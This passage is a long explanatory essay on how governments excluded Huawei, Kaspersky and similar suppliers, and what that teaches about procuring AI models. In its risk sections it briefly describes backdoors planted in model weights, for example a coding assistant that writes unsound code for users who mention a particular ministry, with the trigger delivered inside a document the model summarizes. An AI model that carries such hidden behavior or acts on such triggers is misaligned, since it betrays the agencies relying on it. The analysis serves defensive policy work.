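# What bans on foreign telecom and security software teach about procuring AI models

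## What is a government buying when it buys an AI model?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by governments. For most goods, governments worry about price, quality and delivery. With electronic equipment and software, they also worry that the product may serve someone other than its buyer, and they cannot see inside it to check. For this reason, several governments have rejected equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. They now use the same powers on AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of office software.

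In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (2018), the Norwegian computer scientist Olav Lysne traced the worry to three properties of electronics. Most of what a product can do is invisible to the customer when it ships. Software updates let the manufacturer alter the product long after the sale. And because most equipment connects to the internet, the manufacturer can receive information from it or even operate it remotely. An inspection on delivery therefore covers only the version delivered, and the buyer has to ask whether the supplier will stay trustworthy for as long as the product is in use.

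Some Android phones had all three properties, and their owners were harmed as a result. In November 2016 the American security company Kryptowire discovered that several models were sending the full text of messages, contact lists and call histories to a server in China without the owners' consent. Shanghai Adups Technology, which allegedly supplied code for 700 million phones, cars and other devices, had written the software. Adups said it had made the code for a Chinese manufacturer, and one of its lawyers said it had ended up in phones sold in the United States by mistake. The owners had bought the phones from major online retailers, and probably few had heard of Adups.

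Someone other than the manufacturer can tamper with a product. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had altered routers and servers from Cisco, an American company, to send internet traffic back to the agency. Lysne knew of no evidence that Cisco was aware of this. A state can also work through the supplier. In *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) pointed out that the Chinese government could require Huawei to put back doors into the routers it sells abroad.

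### Four responses

The bluntest response is to exclude the supplier. In an order published in October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to remove those they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order binds only those agencies, so private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

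A buyer can instead inspect the product, as Kryptowire did with the phones. Inspection doesn't require judging the supplier's country or its government, but someone has to be able to find the hidden function and recognize it.

Where inspection is too hard, a buyer can instead control how the product is made. Some governments accredit a chip factory, known as a trusted foundry, to make sensitive chips under security controls. They rely on supervising the work because taking a finished chip apart is slow and may miss something.

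The last option is to accept the product and limit what it can reach. Homeland Security encouraged agencies that had not finished removing DeepSeek to monitor incoming and outgoing traffic, add controls on data leaving the agency, and flag unusual activity. A stricter agency would put the product on a network with no outside connection, so that a function that copies data could not send it out.

A government can effectively exclude a product or limit its use even if nobody understands how the product works. Inspection requires that understanding, and in this respect AI models differ sharply from the software that governments learned to inspect.

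### What a reader can learn from code

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language. A program called a compiler translates it into a compiled program, a file of numeric instructions for a processor. Suppliers usually ship the compiled program and keep the source code private. Specialists can partly reconstruct the source code from the compiled program, but the work is slow. Firmware is software stored inside a device to run its hardware. The Adups code was firmware, stored in a part of the phone that owners rarely look at. In a remote update, the supplier sends new compiled code over the network and the device installs it. Buyers accept remote updates because they also fix security holes that others could exploit.

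Suppose a payments office requires two officials to sign each payment, and wants a program to flag any payment that only one of them has signed. The source code might contain this line, in which `!=` means "differs from":

`if first_signed != second_signed: flag(payment)`

Someone who has never seen the program can tell what the line is for. A dishonest programmer who wanted to spare one company from the check would have to write something like this:

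`if first_signed != second_signed and payee != "Acme": flag(payment)`

Anyone who has the source code and reads that line can see the exemption. The line is hard to find in a product with millions of lines, but its purpose is at least visible in the code.

### What a reader can learn from weights

A neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI models, can do the same job by arithmetic. Let *a* be 1 if the first official has signed and 0 if not, and let *b* stand for the second official in the same way. A very small network could compute:

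- h₁ = the larger of 0 and (a + b)
- h₂ = the larger of 0 and (a + b − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2 × h₂

An output of 1 flags the payment. The −2 in the last line is a weight, one of the network's learned numbers. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) together determine what the network does. The table lists every possible case and shows what happens if someone changes that weight from −2 to −1.

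| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output with −2 | Output with −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the altered weight, the network also flags payments that both officials have signed. But nobody could tell from −2 or −1 alone that the weight has anything to do with signatures or payments. The same number would have a different effect in another network, because its effect depends on all the numbers around it. In this network, a reader can work out what the weight is for by checking the four possible combinations of signatures. A large language model has billions of weights and accepts almost any text as input, so nobody can check every case.

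Developers obtain the weights by training rather than writing them by hand. A program starts with arbitrary weights, runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over all the training data, which for a large language model can run to trillions of tokens, or small pieces of text, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The training program is ordinary source code that a person can read, but it sets out how to adjust the weights, so a reader learns little from it about what the finished weights will do.

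Two further kinds of training can mean that a model has several makers, and the contract may name only the last of them. Fine-tuning is additional training that changes an existing model's weights, for example to improve its handling of a particular language. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a vast scale.

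Researchers can search a model for planted behavior, but no method is equivalent to reading source code line by line. Security staff often detect tampering by comparing a product with a clean copy, but this older safeguard is also limited because, as Lysne observed, the clean copy has to come from the vendor. A buyer of weights can confirm that its file matches the developer's exactly, which rules out tampering in transit but not anything the developer did beforehand.

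### Three forms in which governments buy models

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its supplier or another company. Officials send requests to those servers over a network and receive the results back. Whoever runs the servers can ordinarily see both the requests and the results, can quickly replace the model with another under the same name, and can close the buyer's account. The buyer's main protection against these actions is its contract.

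The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, has written a standard clause for AI purchases, effective October 19, 2026. K. Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes its terms. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. Hosting and support companies may access government data only as far as the work requires. The government may run its own automated assessments of the model and may suspend its use at any time. The right to suspend use helps an agency that has stopped trusting a model, but not one whose supplier has cut off its access.

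Buyers of hosted models seldom receive the weights. In the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told federal agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose them. Agencies must instead request documents such as the developer's summary of how it trained and tested the model. They may also ask whether any of the training took place abroad and whether the developer altered the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules. The memorandum is about political bias, but an agency worried about espionage would want the same answers and would also be relying on the vendor to give them truthfully.

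Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An agency that runs the model on its own machines need not share data with the developer, as NTIA noted. The developer also cannot stop the agency from fine-tuning the model, which can remove safeguards as easily as it can add knowledge of a new subject. Nor can the developer withdraw a downloaded copy, so whoever runs the machines decides when to shut it off. If the agency rents those machines from a cloud company, that company gains some of the power a host would have.

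An agency that holds its own copy of a model can remove two of Lysne's three properties, the remote update and the distant connection, but the hidden contents remain. No one else repairs that copy, so when the developer publishes a better version, the agency has to download, test and install it.

Open weights are also less than full disclosure. GSA's clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters (its weights) are public but whose training code and data are not, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A fully open model has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets all available for public inspection, so an outsider can at least study what went into the training, and not only the resulting weights.

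The third form is a model built into another company's product, such as a tool that summarizes documents or screens job applications. An agency that buys such a product may not know which model it is using. According to Vought, federal agencies commonly get their models this way or through resellers. The agency can then learn about the model or have it changed only if the developer will cooperate through the intermediary.

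GSA's June 2026 draft of the clause distinguished between the companies that might help supply such a product, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a task, and a service provider delivers the finished tool. GSA dropped these definitions from the final text, but they still help show who controls the product. The operator can see the data the tool processes, and so can the service provider if requests pass through its systems. Any of the four may be able to change how the tool behaves, although a developer that has only published weights has no control over copies already in use. The operator and the service provider can each switch the tool off.

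GSA asked for comments on whether its draft clause dealt with changes to a model that covertly affect government data or decisions while the contractor stays the same. The final clause requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and to report material changes, but the contractor can report only the changes it knows about.

### Three risks

The DeepSeek order contains three different complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

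One danger is that data will reach a foreign state. Homeland Security wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the government extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure, and that US officials' prompts could yield useful intelligence. This danger exists even if the product has no defect or hidden function, because it depends on where the data goes and who has legal power over it there.

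Another is ordinary security weakness, meaning mistakes that let a third party in. The department cited research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Software from every country has such flaws, and the usual remedy is to find and repair them. A long list of flaws is a good reason to avoid a product but poor evidence that the supplier means harm.

The remaining complaint is about behavior planted on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. In a well-known case outside computing, the electronics in a series of Volkswagen diesel engines cut emissions whenever they detected a test, but in ordinary driving the engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit. Nobody had spotted this behavior in the chip, and the authorities caught the company by measuring the exhaust.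 An equivalent in a language model might be a coding assistant that writes sound code for everyone except users who mention a particular ministry.

Homeland Security blurred two of these complaints together: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Malware is deliberate, while most vulnerabilities are accidental. The word "malware" also fits models awkwardly. Some file formats for weights can carry conventional malicious code, which a scanner can look for, but a backdoor in the weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, so there is no separate code to find.

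The distinction affects how a government should write its rules. When GSA was revising its clause, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," as Will reported. He is right about the first risk. If an agency downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on an isolated machine, its prompts no longer go to China, and it doesn't need the flawed app. But the risk of planted behavior does depend on who made the model, because whatever the developer trained into the weights arrives with them, though it can do less damage on an isolated machine.

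## On what evidence were Huawei and Kaspersky excluded?

The US government excluded both companies from federal purchasing without publicly proving that either had planted anything in its products. Officials argued that a foreign government could give the supplier orders, that the product had extensive access to the buyer's systems, and that the damage could be severe. Federal courts accepted this reasoning for the government's own purchases. Regulators later used versions of it to block sales to private buyers.

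### The directive against Kaspersky

Antivirus software has privileged access to the whole computer because it has to scan everything for malicious code. It also sends data to its maker and receives updates. *Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok* (Sutherland and Dempsey, 2025) recounts that by the 2010s some US government computers ran Kaspersky's product, while the company's owners, analysts and some of its servers were in Russia. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Marco Rubio asked six intelligence chiefs whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers. All six said no, which showed that they distrusted the company but not what their reasons were.

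In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered civilian agencies to prepare to remove Kaspersky's products. She used a binding operational directive, a compulsory security instruction that the law allows for any "known or reasonably suspected" threat. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave agencies 30 days to find the products and 60 days to submit a plan. Removal was to start at day 90 unless the department decided otherwise based on new information. Kaspersky had 45 days from the notice's publication to reply, and the department promised a decision by day 85, about when removal was due to begin.

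The department had never before used such a directive against a named company, and the law did not require it to hear Kaspersky. It did so anyway, according to Dempsey and Sutherland, who later became the first chief counsel of the department's cybersecurity agency. The department's lawyers used no classified evidence, and they gave Kaspersky the same binder of several hundred unclassified pages that they had given Duke. Kaspersky answered with a large package of its own and an oral presentation. The department then confirmed the removal.

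Jeanette Manfra, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, gave a House subcommittee the department's reasons for excluding Kaspersky. She said that certain Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to compel the company's help and to intercept communications on Russian networks, and that any antivirus program has broad access to the machine it protects. Another witness, Sean Kanuck, added that Russia could use its surveillance laws to reach federal computers through Kaspersky even if the company never agreed to help.

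In its later court complaint, Kaspersky Lab noted that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. In October 2017, after Duke had issued her directive, The Wall Street Journal reported something closer to proof. It wrote that Russian hackers had stolen National Security Agency files from a contractor's home computer, apparently after finding them through Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky said its program had collected the files as suspected malware and that the company had deleted them.

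### Congress's ban and the appeals ruling

Congress went further in section 1634 of the defense authorization act for 2018. From October 2018, no part of the federal government could use hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part." The statute omitted the directive's exemptions for national security systems and for Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

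Kaspersky sued, arguing that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the dispute was over whether the ban was punishment. The most important test was whether the burden on Kaspersky was so out of proportion to any security purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext.

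The appeals court ruled for the government in November 2018. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, wrote that Congress need not wait for a threat "to cause empirically provable consequences." He relied on a "not insignificant probability" that Kaspersky's products could have compromised federal systems and on the size of the harm that would follow, but he quantified neither. He also stressed that everyone else could still buy the products, and he described the government's choice to stop using them as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere."

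Kaspersky had proposed milder measures, such as an expiry date or a condition that it stop operating in Russia. It also said Congress could have relied on debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor from new federal contracts. Tatel answered that debarment would not have removed the software already installed on government computers. He responded to the complaint that many security companies do business in Russia by saying that the experts had warned about Kaspersky in particular, and that Congress could reasonably find its ties different "in degree and kind."

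The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations were true. The judges consulted the hearings only to learn what Congress had heard, and expressly not as proof of what was said. They also dismissed Kaspersky's separate challenge to the Homeland Security directive without considering its merits, because the statute's wider ban would have remained even if the company had won. So neither court decided whether the evidence in the binder justified the directive.

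### From government computers to the whole market

In 2024 the Commerce Department removed the freedom that Tatel had stressed, using a 2019 presidential order that lets it prohibit technology transactions involving a foreign adversary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers starting July 20 and from sending updates to existing customers starting September 29. The case had begun with a Justice Department referral in August 2021, and Kaspersky had answered a subpoena, met officials and filed written objections.

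The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, set out its grounds more fully than Homeland Security had:

- **Jurisdiction.** Kaspersky developed its software largely in Russia, and its founder and majority owner lived there. Russian law obliged it to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency. Kaspersky did not dispute this.
- **Access to data.** The software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from which a program can reach everything on the device. It could also send suspicious files to Kaspersky for analysis, and the company could change daily what counted as suspicious.
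- **Power over updates.** Kaspersky could deliver malicious code through an update. It could also hold back the updates that recognize new viruses, leaving chosen customers exposed.

Kaspersky replied that it had safeguards against inserting malicious code. The bureau answered that the company could help Russian hackers without inserting any, by telling them which devices ran which software and passing on new weaknesses, which it often learned of before the public did. Kaspersky also offered to change its US staffing and operations and proposed technical checks, which the bureau rejected as insufficient. The bureau considered the company's data policies weak protection because Kaspersky's leaders could change them at will.

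This argument is about capability and does not depend on whether the FSB ever issued an order. The bureau said that the quality of the antivirus software was irrelevant. It withheld the appendix containing its detailed reply to Kaspersky's objections because the appendix includes confidential business information.

At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security put three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, "for their cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities." The sales ban did not depend on this accusation about the companies' conduct.

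### Huawei and Section 889

In 2012 the US House intelligence committee finished a year-long investigation of Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company. It concluded that neither could "be trusted to be free of foreign state influence," but made no explicit finding of wrongdoing. It advised government bodies and their contractors to avoid both companies.

Congress turned that advice into law in August 2018, in Section 889 of the defense act for 2019. Judge Mazzant (2020) reproduces the text in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America*. Part A, in force from August 2019, bars federal agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. Part B, in force a year later, bars agencies from contracting with any company that *uses* such equipment. An accounting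 firm could therefore lose a federal contract for having Huawei equipment in its office network, even if the network carried no government data.

In Section 889, Congress exempted equipment that can neither route users' traffic nor inspect it. It also let agencies contract for services that connect to someone else's network, for instance when a phone roams abroad. An agency head may grant a company one waiver of up to two years, but the company must list all the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan to phase it out. The section also covers certain equipment from three Chinese makers of cameras and radios, and the Defense Secretary may add other suppliers reasonably believed to have ties to the Chinese government. Section 889 restricts buying and contracting but, unlike the Kaspersky ban, does not order agencies to remove what they already own.

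Huawei sued over the ban in March 2019. According to Fortune (2019), its chief legal officer, Song Liuping, said that the Chinese government did not own, control or influence the company, and added, "No contrary evidence has been offered." Huawei said in its complaint that the ban would stand even if officials definitively found that it had no connection to the Chinese state. It had received no hearing at which it could answer the accusations.

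The record before Congress consisted mostly of warnings about what China could do. In 2015 the FBI warned that Huawei equipment in American networks would greatly increase the Chinese government's potential access to business communications. Lawmakers had earlier pointed to tens of billions of dollars in export financing from the Chinese government. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, came closest to alleging actual wrongdoing when he accused Huawei in 2013 of giving Beijing detailed inside knowledge of the foreign telecom networks it dealt with. The record, as Mazzant quotes it, includes no evidence for his accusation.

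Critics of Huawei also cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Russia's surveillance laws were used in the same way in the case against Kaspersky. Huawei denies that Chinese law obliges it to put back doors in its equipment.

Mazzant dismissed the suit in February 2020, following the Kaspersky ruling closely. He treated the absence of any finding of wrongdoing as support for the government, reasoning that if Congress had not found Huawei guilty of anything, it had not punished the company. Some senators had talked of putting Huawei out of business, but he held that a few remarks did not show the intent of Congress as a whole. Huawei had suggested independent security testing as a milder alternative. Mazzant cited the House committee's view that testing could create a false sense of security, and noted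 that Huawei had offered no evidence that testing methods had improved since 2012.

He also rejected the claim that the ban was permanent, because the Director of National Intelligence may waive it and Congress can revisit it in the defense act it passes every year. That reasoning is generous to the government, given that Section 889 has no expiry date and Huawei has no right to reconsideration by either route.

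### The Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, extended the restrictions to the private market. In 2019 it barred phone companies from spending a federal subsidy on Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress then told it to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment they already had and to publish a list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, which became the Covered List. The FCC added Huawei to the list in March 2021 and Kaspersky a year later.

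Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. Models authorized before their listing may generally stay on sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The FCC does not judge the evidence itself. When it added foreign-made drones in December 2025, it explained in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) that it had no discretion to refuse once the security agencies had made their determination.

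The drone listing also changed what the government has to show. It covers drones from every foreign country, not only those from a supplier with known ties to a hostile state. The FCC (2026) added foreign-made routers in March, and power inverters and advanced robots followed in July. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as a move from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of technology. Producers can apply for an exemption, but they now have to persuade the government to grant it.

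Economic policy is now also part of the test. In August 2026 the Defense Department, now the Department of War, decided that foreign-produced inverters did not pose the risk if they qualified for a tax credit for domestic production, and the FCC (2026) changed the list accordingly. Eligibility for that credit depends partly on keeping prohibited foreign entities out of the supply chain, so it has some bearing on security, but it does not directly show whether anyone has tampered with a particular inverter.

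The FCC has also started to evaluate products by their components. Under rules in force since October 13, 2026, it blocked a video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

### A standing procedure for exclusion

Passing a law for each supplier is slow, and it gives the supplier little chance to reply. After the Kaspersky dispute Congress created a general procedure in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It works in six steps:

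1. A federal agency or an outside source refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies chaired by the White House budget office.
2. The council studies public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion, removal or both.
3. The supplier receives notice of the recommendation and, as far as national security allows, of the information behind it. It has 30 days to respond.
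4. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.
5. An agency that cannot comply may ask the official who issued the order for an exception.
6. The supplier may challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, which asks among other things whether the record supports it.

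An exclusion order bars a supplier or product from new purchases, while a removal order requires taking products out of systems already in use. The first public order did both. The Director of National Intelligence issued it against Acronis, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, and has no end date, but the director's office did not publish it until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

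The order covers intelligence agencies and contracts involving systems for especially sensitive intelligence. But within days, the General Services Administration took Acronis products off its online store and told the companies on its general supply contracts, which serve many agencies, that the order would apply to them too. Inside Government Contracts, a blog of the law firm Covington, found nothing in the rules to stop other agencies from adopting the order.

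Contractors do much of the enforcement. They must check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months, make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied or used a banned product, and report any they find within three business days. They must then report what they are doing about it within ten business days. They must also write these duties into their subcontracts (a "flowdown").

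Neither Morgan Lewis nor Covington's blog gives a reason for the exclusion of Acronis. If the evidence was secret, Acronis would find the exclusion hard to challenge, because the Act lets the government show sensitive material to the judges without showing it to the supplier. Kaspersky lost its challenge, but it had seen the binder of evidence against it. In the 2025 Supreme Court case over the video app TikTok, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed his colleagues' refusal to consider evidence that had been withheld from the company. Sutherland and Dempsey read his remarks as a warning against bans based on classified material.

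### Criteria in Europe and China

The European Union began with general criteria and left decisions about particular companies to its member states. In a joint risk assessment in 2019, the member states listed what could make a 5G supplier vulnerable to interference by a foreign government: strong links between the supplier and that government, the country's laws (especially where democratic checks are absent), the supplier's ownership, and the government's ability to apply pressure, for instance through the place of manufacture. They also considered product quality and the supplier's ability to keep delivering. The 5G toolbox, a set of recommended measures released in January 2020, advised governments to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of their networks.

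Governments followed that advice unevenly. In 2023 the European Commission said Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but by then only ten of the 27 member states had restricted such suppliers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make the system binding by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The EU could then designate countries of concern and list high-risk suppliers from them, and mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' key components. The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

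China has acted on similar suspicions. In 2014 its central procurement agency left Kaspersky and the American company Symantec off its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese companies. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. It cited "relatively serious" security problems but did not publish them. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli suppliers because they feared the software could send confidential information abroad.

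### The charge of guilt by nationality

Huawei objected to the EU proposal much as it had in Texas, saying that Europe would be excluding suppliers for their country of origin instead of on factual evidence and technical standards. China's foreign ministry regularly accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. The objection has force because a supplier can do almost nothing to answer an argument about what it could do. A clean record does not help, since a company that has never received a secret order looks the same from outside as one that has received an order and is waiting to carry it out.

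The argument for excluding a supplier without proof is that waiting for proof means waiting until the damage is done. In May 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc., et al. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that the security of government networks depends on acting swiftly against perceived threats. The victim of espionage through a trusted program may also never find any trace of it. When other antivirus products are available, even a small chance of a severe breach can justify switching.

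This reply is convincing for a buyer that chooses its own software, but less so for a ban on sales to everyone. A private customer might reasonably accept a risk that an intelligence agency would not. The reply is also most convincing when the evidence concerns the particular supplier. Tatel upheld the Kaspersky ban partly because Congress had heard reasons to treat that company differently from others operating in Russia. The objection is strongest against a ban on all foreign-made routers, which involves no such comparison.

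### Which grounds apply to an AI developer?

The argument from jurisdiction applies equally to AI models, because it concerns the company and not its technology. A government that can compel an antivirus maker to cooperate can compel an AI developer too. China or a European state could make the same argument about an American developer.

How much an AI model can access depends on how the buyer uses it. Antivirus software needs access to the whole machine, whereas a chatbot receives only what officials type or upload. A coding assistant with permission to open files and run commands has access much closer to Kaspersky's, although the agency can narrow those permissions in a way it could not with antivirus software. The developer usually sees the data only if it hosts the model.

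Power over updates also matters mainly for a hosted model. Its developer can change or withdraw it, much as Kaspersky could have sent a malicious update or withheld a useful one. A downloaded model, unlike antivirus software, stays useful without daily updates.

The Commerce Department's point about inside knowledge applies even to downloaded weights. A developer knows how it trained the model, may know which inputs make it misbehave, and could share that knowledge with an intelligence service. But to use it, someone would have to get those inputs to the agency's copy, perhaps in a document the model is asked to summarize.

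US agencies could therefore exclude the developer of a hosted model on the grounds used against Kaspersky, without finding a backdoor. Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek relies partly on the same reasoning, applied to Chinese law and access to data. When model weights run on an isolated machine, the main worry is planted behavior. The Kaspersky and Huawei rulings offer less support for excluding those weights, because both concerned products that handle data on connected networks.

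## What did reading the suppliers' source code prove?

In Huawei's lawsuit, Judge Mazzant rejected independent testing as an alternative to a ban. Britain had already been trying such testing for nine years. Security-cleared staff read Huawei's source code, product by product, and reported to the government and the phone companies. They found hundreds of weaknesses, which the government's experts did not blame on the Chinese state. But for most of that time, the staff could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

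### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Commsrisk, a website about telecom risk, called it "an unusual arrangement" because Huawei paid for the center but the center answered to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

An Oversight Board supervised the work from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the center itself, government departments and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes further protections against Huawei's influence. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and the NCSC approved the list of products to examine. Every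 employee needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, and three who failed vetting in 2017 had to leave.

Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the center operated independently of Huawei's headquarters. It found only small faults, such as missing sign-offs and late deliveries of hardware, though the board had told it not to assess the quality of the technical work. Money interfered with the center's work at least once, in 2021, when the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the center examined.

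At the end of 2018 the center had about 38 staff, with Huawei's source code, its hardware and working replicas of customers' networks. The center completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018, and aimed to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

### Seventy copies of OpenSSL

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the center's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. A year later it could offer "only limited assurance." The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) repeated that judgment and added detailed counts of defects.

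Many of the counts come from the software of a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network by radio. The inspectors compared two major versions of the software to see whether Huawei's engineering was improving. Among other things, they looked for OpenSSL, a free encryption library that handles data arriving from the network.

| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
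|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |

Duplicates matter because when someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei has to find and fix every copy. The later version was much tidier but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory without checking that it fits. An attacker who sends too much data to such a function may be able to overwrite adjacent memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, more than 400 of the direct calls to one family of text-copying functions, about 22 percent, were to unsafe versions.

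In some places the source code was misleading. Huawei's programmers had instructed the compiler to replace a function called `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` with the ordinary, unsafe `memcpy`, discarding the limit on size. Anyone checking the code for unsafe calls would see the name and assume the call was safe. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice." They were probably hiding it from Huawei's own quality checks, but a spy could use the same method.

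The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that the NCSC did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019), but the board had not written that. The NCSC had assessed only the flaws inspectors found, and it expected more in products they had not yet examined. A spy who knew about an accidental flaw could also use it as well as a deliberate one, and a deliberate flaw made to look like carelessness would be hard to distinguish from an accidental one.

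In its next report, which covered 2019, the board repeated that the defects did not come from state interference, according to TechRound's *Vulnerability in Huawei Equipment GCHQ Discovers*. That year the inspectors found a flaw so severe that they withheld it from Huawei, though they saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The counts have no published baseline. In 2020 the NCSC wrote that it had agreed such a special arrangement only with Huawei. Nobody ran a centre like the one in Banbury for the rival manufacturers Ericsson and Nokia, so the reports show that Huawei fell short of good industry practice but not whether its competitors did better.

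The NCSC defended the center by arguing that finding so many problems was "an indication of the model working properly." Its experts now understood the installed equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency. A ban on new purchases would not have provided this benefit.

### Was it the same program?

The inspectors read source code, but the phone networks ran compiled programs. Connecting the two took four steps:

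1. Huawei sent a copy of its source code to Banbury.
2. The inspectors read it and reported the flaws.
3. Huawei compiled its own copy in China and delivered the compiled program to the phone companies.
4. The inspectors compiled their copy and compared the result with the program that Huawei had delivered.

A match in step 4 would show that the inspectors had read the source code used to build the product. Without a match, Huawei could have sent Banbury one version and built the product from another, or it could have lost track of which source code went into which product. The evidence pointed to the second, more innocent explanation.

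Even step 1 had gone wrong, because headquarters had been extracting only part of the source code for delivery to Banbury. When Huawei sent everything again in 2017, the inspectors noticed that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

Step 4 failed because compiling the same source code twice often produces two different files. For example, if a compiler writes the date and time into each program, files compiled on Monday and Tuesday will differ by a few bytes even if the source hasn't changed. An inspector has to work out whether each difference is a date or an extra instruction, and a large product may have thousands of differences. A reproducible build prevents them. Everyone uses the same compiler version and settings on a clean machine, and nothing in the process depends on the clock, so anyone with the source code can produce exactly the same program file.

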